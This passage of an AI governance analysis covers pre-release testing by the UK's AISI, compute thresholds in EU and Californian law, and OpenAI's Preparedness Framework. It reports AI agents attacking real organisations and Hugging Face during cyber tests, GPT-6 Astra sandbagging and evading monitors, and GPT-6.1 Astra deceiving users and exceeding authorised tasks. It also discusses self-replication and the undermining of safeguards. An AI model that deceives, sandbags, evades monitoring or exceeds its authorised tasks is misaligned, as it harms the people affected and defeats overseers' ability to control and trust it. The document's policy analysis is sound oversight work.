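This arrangement proved fragile in September 2026. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI early access, the first time it had excluded AISI from pre-release testing. Only days earlier, AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Later that month, ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* described reports that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until US officials had tested them.

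NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that Britain regained access in October, after ministers lobbied the US government. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but acknowledged that a country relying on someone else's technology can't assume permanent access.

#### Changes to companies' safeguards

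The best public evidence that AISI's tests have changed a company's safeguards dates from September 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic described their work with AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CyberScoop reported that government researchers had found previously unknown vulnerabilities and methods of attack. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* credits the two institutes' feedback with helping the company improve its security. NIST, the US agency that houses CAISI, says both companies made concrete improvements as a result of CAISI's research in partnership with AISI.

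This is good evidence that government testing led to better safeguards, since the companies that controlled the changes confirmed them. AISI's contribution is harder to judge, because the two institutes worked together and NIST gives most of the credit to its own centre. The companies might also have found some of the flaws themselves a few weeks later. These accounts include no example of a company delaying or cancelling a release because of AISI's tests.

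#### Changes in government

The clearest example within government is a change to AISI's own work. In August 2026 it disclosed that AI agents had acted against real people and organisations during a cybersecurity test, using internet access that AISI had provided for realism. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it responded by pausing its riskiest cyber tests, restricting internet access, monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidering their design. AISI resumed most testing around the start of October. The finding, the decision and the date are all public, but the finding came from an accident, and AISI could act on it without anyone else's agreement.

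Effects on the rest of government are much harder to trace. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says that AISI's findings inform policy and help companies make deployment decisions, but it doesn't name any such decision. In October 2026 Narayan announced that the government would develop procedures for incidents involving AI agents. AISI's accident may have contributed, but The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* reports that Narayan's speech referred to a different incident, in which an OpenAI agent accessed information on an Australian government website without permission.

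Some of AISI's influence may be invisible to the public. A company that expects a rigorous test may fix a weakness before AISI sees the model, and AISI can't publish every weakness it finds without helping attackers. It could still publish yearly totals of the serious flaws it reported, those that companies fixed before release, and the models it received too late to finish testing.

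## Training-compute thresholds in European and Californian law

AISI needs a company's consent to test its models. Legislators can make safety work compulsory, but they first have to decide which models to cover. The European Union and California both use training compute to decide. The threshold is 10^25 operations in the EU's AI Act and 10^26 in California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53).

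Compute is a convenient basis for a legal threshold. The research group Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, writes in its essay *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* that developers roughly settle the amount before training begins, auditors can check it afterwards, and regulators can compare it across companies. By contrast, nobody can test what a model can do until it exists. But legislators chose these thresholds to find dangerous models, so both laws depend on the empirical question of whether training compute still tracks dangerous capability.

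### The European presumption

*Article 51* of the EU AI Act, as published online by the European Commission, places a general-purpose model in the stricter "systemic risk" category if it has high-impact capabilities. Regulators can establish these capabilities with tests and benchmarks, but they don't have to if training used more than 10^25 operations, because the Act then presumes the model has them.

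Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. In the same notification, the developer can contest the classification by arguing that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The burden of proof is on the developer. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model remains classified as posing systemic risk.

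The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The criteria in the European Union's *Annex XIII* (2024) include compute, the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training), and the size and quality of the training data. A developer can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, but must give new reasons.

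The compliance guide *GPAI models* quotes the extra duties for this category. Developers must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, and evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses. The Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

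The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, without a new law. Article 51 requires it to do so when necessary to keep up with developments such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware, but sets no date for a review. The EU last amended the AI Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, a package of simplifications and new prohibitions. The consolidated text from later that month keeps the threshold at 10^25.

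### The Californian definition

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. According to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's guide, a frontier model is a general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (which rewards a model for good answers) or other material modification. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, and the state's attorney general can seek civil penalties, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025).

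According to a committee analysis for the California Assembly, the law sets two levels of duty. Developers with annual revenues above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. They must also publish a transparency report for each model they release. Smaller developers above the compute threshold must publish a less detailed report. The law requires developers to explain whether and how they manage these risks, but it doesn't set a safety standard.

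California's Department of Technology must advise legislators on redefining the law's scope, with the first review expected by January 2027, according to a bill analysis from the California Legislature. The department can only make recommendations, so legislators would have to pass another law to move the threshold or to cover a dangerous model below it. The European Commission can designate such a model without new legislation. California's legislators partly anticipated this problem in *California SB 53* (2025), which includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

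### How quickly a fixed threshold goes out of date

An explanatory clause in the European Union's *AI Act Documents* states that thresholds should strongly predict a model's capabilities and systemic risk. Compute was a reasonable predictor when legislators drafted the Act. According to Epoch AI, 90–99% of training compute then went into pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, and more pre-training consistently produced more capable models.

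Better algorithms weaken this relationship because they let developers reach the same level of ability with less compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly this happens. The team, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to place the models on a single scale of capability. They then used this equation:

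capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. The estimate of k averaged 0.168 across three generations of Meta's Llama models, which were chosen because the models within each generation shared a training method. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of about six each year, or exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168).

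At that rate, a capability that takes 10^25 operations today will take about 2.8 × 10^23 (10^25 ÷ 6²) in two years. A developer could then train an equally capable model with less than 3% of the compute that triggers the European presumption.

The rate is very uncertain, mostly because the three Llama generations gave different values of k. These are some of Ho and colleagues' estimates and what each would mean for a threshold:

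| Basis of the estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Needed two years later for what took 10^25 | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 4 times | 6.3 × 10^23 | 20 months |
| Average of three generations | 6 times | 2.8 × 10^23 | 15 months |
| Models with the best algorithms, instead of the most capable | 9 times | 1.2 × 10^23 | 13 months |
| Llama 3.1 | 20 times | 2.5 × 10^22 | 9 months |

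Estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls range from no improvement to a fiftyfold fall each year. On the central estimate, the tenfold gap between the two laws' thresholds equals about 15 months of progress. A capability that took 10^26 operations when Newsom signed SB 53 would take about 1.2 × 10^25 by early December 2026.

Ho and colleagues assume that algorithms improve equally fast at every scale, but acknowledge that this may be wrong. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a technique that makes a training run of 10^20 operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient. If many improvements work this way, small models have gained less than the average, and a regulator need not lower the threshold as far. But the rate of algorithmic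 improvement may have risen since 2025, given METR's estimate that Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast as before (discussed in thezvi, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

Whether to raise or lower a compute threshold depends on the purpose of the law, so even a precise rate of algorithmic progress would not settle the question. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. A model that was at the frontier in 2024 may therefore no longer qualify in 2026, and if frontier developers keep using more compute, the Commission could have a reason to raise the threshold. But a model that can help a novice make a pathogen does not become safer when a better model comes out. Legislators who want to guard against a fixed level of danger should lower the threshold as algorithms improve.

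### Capable models below 10^26

The most direct evidence about the Californian threshold came from Anthropic, which it regulates. On 4 December 2026 the company's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high.

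The same day, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10^26 could miss capable models if regulators relied on it alone, according to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. He added that the threshold had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside the rules. Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has proposed 10^25 for large developers.

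Anthropic has a commercial interest in how governments regulate its rivals, but McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently. His expectation suggests that some Claude models fall between 10^25 and 10^26, where the European presumption already applies.

The disclosure does not show how many of these models fall outside the Californian definition. Anthropic did not give a figure for each model, and the legal total may be higher than the company's. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), another Chinese report, describes the figures as the compute for a single training run, while SB 53 also counts compute used for later modifications. Anthropic publishes safety results for its models anyway, but a more secretive company could train an equally capable model below the threshold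 without having to publish a report on it.

Epoch AI explains how a model can become much more capable with little extra training compute. OpenAI's o1, probably built on GPT-4o, had extra training in reasoning and took longer to produce each answer. It scored 77% on a set of difficult science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o. Epoch AI estimates that the extra training used less than 10% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o, and that using the same amount for more pre-training would have made almost no difference.

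A developer can also train a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher." One early student kept 97% of its teacher's ability and needed only 3% of the compute. Regulators typically count the student's training compute but not the teacher's, even though the teacher largely determines what the student can learn. Finally, access to tools such as web search can make a finished model more capable without further training.

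### Results that would keep, lower or replace the thresholds

Epoch AI notes that if better pre-training algorithms were the only change, regulators could update the threshold from time to time. The other changes are harder to correct for, because two models with the same training compute can now have very different abilities. Regulators therefore need to know how well any compute threshold separates dangerous models from harmless ones.

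Independent testers could find out by examining models on both sides of the current line. In an invented example, they test 100 models and find that 20 give substantial help with a serious attack. The table shows how many dangerous and harmless models each threshold would cover, for three possible sets of results:

| Threshold | Results that favour keeping 10^26 | Results that favour lowering it to 10^25 | Results that favour replacing it |
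|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 19 dangerous, 5 harmless | 8 dangerous, 2 harmless | 5 dangerous, 4 harmless |
| 10^25 | 20 dangerous, 30 harmless | 19 dangerous, 12 harmless | 10 dangerous, 25 harmless |
| 10^24 | 20 dangerous, 60 harmless | 20 dangerous, 45 harmless | 17 dangerous, 60 harmless |

With the results in the last column, no threshold works well. Even a threshold of 10^24 would miss three dangerous models and cover three-quarters of the harmless ones. Legislators would do better to use a measure of capability, or to regulate large developers as organisations, which Epoch AI also suggests.

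The existing studies provide only part of this information. Ho and colleagues measured general ability, not danger, and Kaplan's disclosure concerns one company, Anthropic. The disclosure does show that a model can advance the frontier on less than 10^26 operations. That is a good reason for California to lower its threshold now, since the main burden would be publishing more reports. The case for changing the European threshold is weaker, because the Commission can already designate a model below 10^25 and the disclosure does not identify a frontier model that small.

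### What a capability-based trigger would have to measure

Pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, could replace compute as the basis for thresholds. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that companies use it to set common limits on development. Unlike compute, it reflects improvements in pre-training algorithms. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the idea but pointed out that scores are hard to compare between companies because they use different data and divide text into units differently.

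Kaplan mainly objects that loss does not reflect what a model learns after pre-training. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives some of his figures. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and scored 137 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. OpenAI's o3 had a higher loss, 0.902, but scored 149. A limit of 0.89 would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Ho and colleagues also rank o3 well above GPT-4.5.

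An index of general ability would avoid that mistake, but it has other weaknesses as a legal trigger. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other, while the frontier was rising by 0.55 units a year. A threshold in the middle of that group would separate models whose abilities differ by only a few months of progress. A single score also hides specialisation. Claude models did better than expected from their overall scores on a coding benchmark and worse on one that used images, so a general index could underestimate a model that is unusually good at writing attack code.

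A legal trigger based on dangerous capability would have to use something like an uplift study. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack. The law would have to specify how large a difference the model must make and who runs the test. It would also have to specify which tools the model may use, because a company could keep a model's score low by testing it without tools.

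Such measurements can be very imprecise. METR estimates the length of the software tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they would take a human programmer. For one model, plausible values ranged from 5 to 66 hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. If a law set the limit at 20 hours, that result would not show whether the model exceeded it, so legislators would have to decide in advance whether to give developers the benefit of the doubt. The problem may be growing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

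A test required only at release would come too late to limit the risks of using a model inside the company before then. Anthropic's charts include three unreleased models, and 机器之心 reports that the one from November scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. Kaplan wants capability benchmarks alongside direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, outside auditors based at the company, and a delay before developers use a frontier model to build its successor.

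Compute would still be useful alongside a capability test, because a regulator with few staff has to choose which models to test. LawAI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* defends a compute threshold as a way to identify the models that deserve closer scrutiny. A threshold used this way should be low, because wasting some time on a harmless model is better than missing a dangerous one that may reach the public.

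### The dispute over evidence

The choice of threshold is part of a wider dispute about how much evidence governments need before they regulate AI. In 2024 Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, and 16 co-authors argued that policies which commit a government heavily should meet a high standard of evidence. They set four milestones:

- a classification of the risks
- research on how much AI adds to each risk
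- a classification of possible policies
- a blueprint that matches policies to conditions in society

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Stephen Casper and two co-authors reply that the milestones are easy to agree with but too vague for anyone to tell when researchers have met them. For example, an existing database of AI risks arguably met the first milestone before Bommasani and colleagues proposed it. Casper's group worries that opponents of regulation could use such open-ended demands to postpone it indefinitely, as tobacco and fossil-fuel companies did by calling for more research. The group also complains that the 2024 article did not disclose five of its 17 authors' ties to AI companies.

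Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to label ingredients is a process rule. They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but they see it as a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because registration and documentation produce the missing evidence. If a compute threshold wrongly requires a company to register a model, the company has to do some extra paperwork, a burden they consider practically negligible.

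Bommasani and a partly overlapping group, who disclosed their company ties, moved closer to this position in 2025. They acknowledged that companies had exploited scientific uncertainty to delay regulation, and urged governments to adopt policies that generate evidence, such as encouraging tests before release, requiring public disclosure and protecting outside researchers from legal threats. But they warned against relying entirely on training compute or cost to decide who has extra duties, and wanted any such criteria to have a specified process for updates.

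California's threshold supports that warning. Casper and colleagues' point about paperwork applies to harmless models above the threshold, but a poorly chosen threshold also leaves capable models below it. Officials who receive reports only on models trained with more than 10^26 operations could wrongly believe they are monitoring all the most capable models. Legislators who think a threshold imposes little burden may also feel little urgency about correcting it.

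The best reply from Casper's side is that a law can help regulators find its flaws. Outsiders overestimated the compute used to train Claude until Anthropic chose to publish its figures, and other companies may never do so. One of Casper and colleagues' 15 proposals would require frontier developers to document their compute use. With such records, Californian officials could have learned in early 2026 that frontier models were falling below the threshold. The European Commission is better placed, because a developer's notification must include the information needed to show that its model meets the condition.

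Much of the disagreement disappears once it is clear what duty a threshold would trigger. California mainly requires developers to publish information, so the evidence from Anthropic is enough to justify a lower threshold there. Blocking the release of every model trained with more than a certain amount of compute would require much better evidence, because such a ban could prohibit many harmless models and still allow dangerous ones. The European duties fall between these cases because developers must reduce risks as well as report them.

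Neither law fully meets Bommasani and colleagues' demand for a clear updating process. The AI Act gives the Commission reasons to change the threshold but sets no deadline. In California, the Department of Technology gives advice on a schedule, but the law doesn't specify a test result that would require a change. The first review could specify one by stating what share of dangerous models the threshold may miss before the department recommends a lower number or a different measure.

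## OpenAI's rule for which risks can hold back a release

The European and Californian laws use training compute to decide which models need extra safety work. OpenAI instead tests what its models can do and applies capability thresholds. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) divides dangerous abilities into tracked categories and research categories. If a model reaches a threshold in a tracked category, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. Staff also study abilities in the research categories, but no result there automatically holds back a release.

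This version dates from 15 April 2025 and replaced one from December 2023. OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) to revise it again, but appears not to have published a revision by early December.

### The five criteria

OpenAI tracks an ability only if the risk it creates meets all five of these criteria:

- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable causal path from the ability to severe harm.
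- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
- **Net new:** nobody could cause the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools available without frontier AI, such as those of 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm immediately, or have no feasible way to prevent it once the outcome has occurred.

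OpenAI sets a much higher bar for severity than the 2025 expert survey or California's law. A risk that California expects a company to address in its published framework may therefore be too small for OpenAI to track. OpenAI says its other safety measures cover less severe harms.

A risk must meet all five of OpenAI's criteria to be on the tracked list, whereas in the expert survey a high score for importance could make up for a low one for tractability. Researchers can also use a failed criterion to decide what to work on. If nobody can measure a risk, they need a test, and if nobody can explain how it would cause severe harm, they need a better model of the threat.

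### What OpenAI tracks and what it studies

Each of the three tracked categories has two thresholds:

| Tracked category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with only basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the work of making one without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important software flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carries out novel attacks when given only a broad goal |
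| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research and development |

A High rating requires stronger security and, for biology and cybersecurity, safeguards against misuse before release. A Critical rating requires safeguards during development as well, and OpenAI says it will halt further development until it has specified those safeguards. It may relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. In that case, OpenAI must announce the change, remain more protective than the rival and judge that the overall risk will not meaningfully increase.

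The research group has five categories:

| Research category | Ability | Potential response |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range autonomy | Carrying out a long series of harmful actions without human direction | Report on safeguards against a misaligned model, one that acts against its developer's intentions |
| Sandbagging | Performing differently in tests than in real use | Use better testing methods, or assume a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability |
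| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Surviving, copying itself, resisting shutdown and gathering resources | Make this a tracked category |
| Undermining safeguards | Deceiving overseers or sabotaging controls | Show that the safeguards withstand this behaviour |
| Nuclear and radiological | Helping someone create a nuclear or radiological threat | Strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government |

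The research categories therefore have some indirect influence on releases, but the responses for long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards apply only to models already rated High or Critical in a tracked category. This limit matters less than it did in April 2025. In *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance*, OpenAI reported that its models' scores on hacking challenges rose from 27% to 76% between August and November 2025, and that it was planning as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity.

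An April 2025 critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, pointed out that only the cybersecurity category triggers safeguards against misalignment. The response for long-range autonomy is broader, but OpenAI describes it only as "potential."

Under OpenAI's filter, a risk such as nuclear weapons can be a research priority without being able to hold back a release. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks from the tracked group to the research group, mainly because the necessary expertise is classified and nobody can fully study the subject outside a classified setting. Building a nuclear weapon also requires fissile material and specialised equipment, which a model can't supply. OpenAI still considers nuclear risks likely to be much more severe than radiological ones and gives them priority in its research.

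### What it would take to track autonomous replication

Autonomous replication is the only research category for which OpenAI lists tracking as the potential response. OpenAI considers the threat models too immature for now and does not specify what evidence would be enough to start tracking it, but the five criteria suggest what researchers would have to show.

The first step would be a plausible account of how a model could keep itself running outside OpenAI's control. The definition excludes harm that depends on abilities in the tracked categories, so a model that breaks into other people's servers would count mainly as a cybersecurity risk. A better example would be a model that earns money, rents servers under a false name and installs copies of itself.

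A test could give the model a small budget in a simulated internet, delete the original after it has copied itself, and measure how long the copies survive. OpenAI would need to choose a threshold in advance and check that success in the simulation predicts success outside it. Researchers would also have to show that defenders could not simply find the copies and switch them off.

The severity criterion may be the hardest to meet. Someone would have to explain how the copies could kill thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage without using the model's biological or hacking abilities, which are two of the most obvious routes to such harm.

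OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, would review the evidence and could recommend a change. The chief executive or their delegate makes the final decision, which a board committee can review and the board can reverse. OpenAI's leadership appoints the advisory group and can decide without it. So an outside researcher cannot make OpenAI adopt a test, even an excellent one.

If OpenAI waits until a model can replicate before making replication a tracked category, staff will have to write the thresholds and choose the safeguards after they already have a dangerous model. They could draft both now and revise them as the tests improve.

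No research category is known to have moved into the tracked group since April 2025. The revision that month mostly moved risks from the tracked group to the research group. OpenAI split model autonomy, previously a tracked category, into three parts and kept only self-improvement in the tracked group. It promised to review the framework at least once a year and to publish summaries of findings on research categories where feasible, but set no deadlines for developing the missing tests.

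It is also unclear who now does this work. iXBT's *OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team in late July 2026 and divided the work among other teams. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

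Persuasion was a tracked category in the first version of the framework but is now in neither group. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI said that these risks did not fit its criteria, including the definition of severe harm, and that many of them needed solutions from society as a whole. It now handles persuasion through rules for its models' behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.

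The first reason is a fair argument against tracking persuasion. Propaganda usually works gradually and alongside many other influences, so it is difficult to attribute thousands of deaths to one model or to say when the harm became irreversible. But this doesn't explain why persuasion is not a research category, since OpenAI created the research categories for abilities that might contribute to severe harm but do not yet meet the criteria for tracking. The second reason is weaker, because OpenAI tracks biological risks even though biological attacks also require a response from society, including better pandemic preparedness.

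In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how its practices meet legal requirements in California and the EU. According to iXBT, the new framework covers manipulation and loss of control as well as cyberattacks and weapons. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

### How a Critical rating changed GPT-6 Astra's safeguards

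OpenAI first applied the Critical threshold to GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, while Astra was still in development, the company concluded that it could not rule out Critical ability in cybersecurity. It began monitoring all use of Astra with tools. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company also paused any Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

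According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra scored 100% on a test of turning 41 known flaws in browser software into attacks. The score may have been too high because Astra could remember some older flaws. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and used a different one it remembered. OpenAI built another test from flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff, on which Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had previously reported. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a well-defended browser and gained full control of a well-defended operating system.

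OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced the Critical rating on 1 September, two days before Astra's release. By then OpenAI had trained Astra to refuse more requests for help with attacks. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to get around its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and added a system that can stop Astra if it takes unauthorised actions. OpenAI estimates that similar monitoring inside the company adds about 20% to the computing needed for the monitored work.

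This is good evidence that a test result changed the safeguards on a released model. But the rating did not cause every delay. OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity test in July.

In 2025, OpenAI said it expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical threshold. Instead, it set out the new safeguards in blog posts and the system card. It continued some development under stricter controls and restarted a large training run on 28 August. OpenAI itself judged that these safeguards were sufficient.

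### Risks that nobody can measure well

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a post on the blog thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI's framework applies only to specific, named and measurable dangers. The least understood risks may therefore not delay a release, because researchers don't yet know how to test for them. A company might also have less reason to invest in a test that could give it another reason to delay its products.

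The best reply is that a threshold nobody can test gives staff no guidance. If OpenAI banned the release of any model "capable of escaping human control," one employee could argue that every model qualified and another that none did. The decision would depend on who was more persuasive or senior.

That is a good argument against writing a vague threshold, but OpenAI still has to decide what to do when it has no threshold. In the earlier invented example about the value of information, a company with no test should add safeguards because they cost less than the expected harm. The same reasoning could justify, for example, keeping a model off the open internet before anyone has a reliable test of autonomous replication.

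OpenAI's own biology tests show that a risk can be tracked on quite weak measurements. It uses these four to look for signs of Critical ability:

| Test | Provisional threshold | Astra's best score |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting whether altered virus shells will package successfully | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| Predicting how mutations affect a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Predicting which mammals' cells certain bat coronaviruses can enter | 0.75 | 0.45 |
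| Predicting mutations in a virus that infects bacteria (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

OpenAI says the last three thresholds were difficult to set, and it based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. None of the tests measures whether a model can help make a weapon. OpenAI retired an earlier test after some versions of the model inferred from a label in the software that each question had exactly one right answer. The tests and thresholds are reasonable first attempts, but if they are good enough for biology, OpenAI could also set a provisional threshold for autonomous replication. However, a poor test could reassure people about a model that deserves more scrutiny.

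Astra's release illustrates the gap. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the model could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when asked to carry out sabotage. Both findings belong to research categories, and neither stopped the release. OpenAI noted that it had obtained these results largely by telling the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. But some of Astra's safeguards rely on reading its reasoning, and OpenAI has not said how much evasion would make them inadequate.

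A few weeks later, OpenAI held back a model over risks outside the tracked categories. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the company cancelled a planned October launch because GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor and tended to go beyond the tasks users had authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar."

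The tracked list therefore does not contain every risk that can stop a release. But OpenAI has not published the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed to meet, so outsiders can't tell whether the company would apply it under more commercial pressure. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) added that the company now uses safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and then to public release.

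OpenAI could revise its framework to require a delay whenever a new model deceives users significantly more often than a fixed earlier model does on the same tests. This would leave less of the decision to OpenAI's discretion and would not require a perfect measure of deception. Because the earlier model stays fixed, the rule would also catch the kind of gradual increase that Wei warns about.

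## A trial of AI help in biology and the decision to release a model

An uplift study can directly measure whether a model helps people work in a laboratory, which the biology tests OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra don't do. In the summer of 2025, the nonprofit Active Site ran the largest such study to date in a physical biology laboratory. Before each release, AI companies must decide whether the model helps novices with biological work enough to require stronger safeguards. The trial bears on that decision, which Anthropic had to make a month before the trial began.

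### Anthropic's if-then commitments

Since September 2023, Anthropic has published its if-then commitments in its Responsible Scaling Policy. When a model reaches a capability threshold, the policy requires a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). Under ASL-2, the baseline, Anthropic trained its models to refuse dangerous requests and protected them against opportunistic theft. ASL-3 adds protection against more sophisticated attackers, other than governments, who want to steal a model or use it to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

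In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 while acknowledging that it had not determined whether the model needed it. Under the company's policy, the stricter level also applies to a model that it has not yet found to be far enough below the threshold. Anthropic had judged that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need ASL-3, but according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it prepared the safeguards anyway because it expected that upcoming models might need them.

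Separate AI systems called classifiers help prevent misuse by checking requests and answers in real time and blocking a narrow class of harmful content. They are designed to block extended help with a weapon rather than single facts that anyone can look up. Anthropic also introduced more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of a model's weights. One limits how quickly data can leave the computers that hold them. Because the weights are so large, a thief would need a long time to copy them out at that speed, which gives the company a chance to notice.

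The classifiers need some extra computing power and sometimes block legitimate questions. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the protections if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold, so a good study could still have led to changes in them after the release.

### Why biology benchmarks stopped being enough

For several years, companies could rule out much of the risk by giving a model a biology test. If it did worse than experts, it probably couldn't help a novice much. This argument stopped working in early 2025, when OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR. But a high score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, because a novice may misunderstand excellent written advice or contaminate the sample while following it.

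Experts nevertheless take such scores seriously. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

The grantmaker Open Philanthropy invited proposals in early 2025 for evaluations that could "rule in (not just rule out)" serious risks, meaning that a high score would be compelling evidence that a model could cause serious harm. Part of its reason was that if-then commitments depend on accurate tests. It asked for tasks that take leading experts days, and for evidence that scores would match real-world performance. Open Philanthropy expected grants to range from $200,000 to $5 million and to last six months to two years.

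The call usefully describes what was missing, but it was for benchmarks of AI agents working alone, not trials with people. Its preferred subjects included cyberattacks and AI research but not biology, although applicants could propose other dangers if they explained how an AI ability would lead to catastrophe.

### 153 novices in a laboratory

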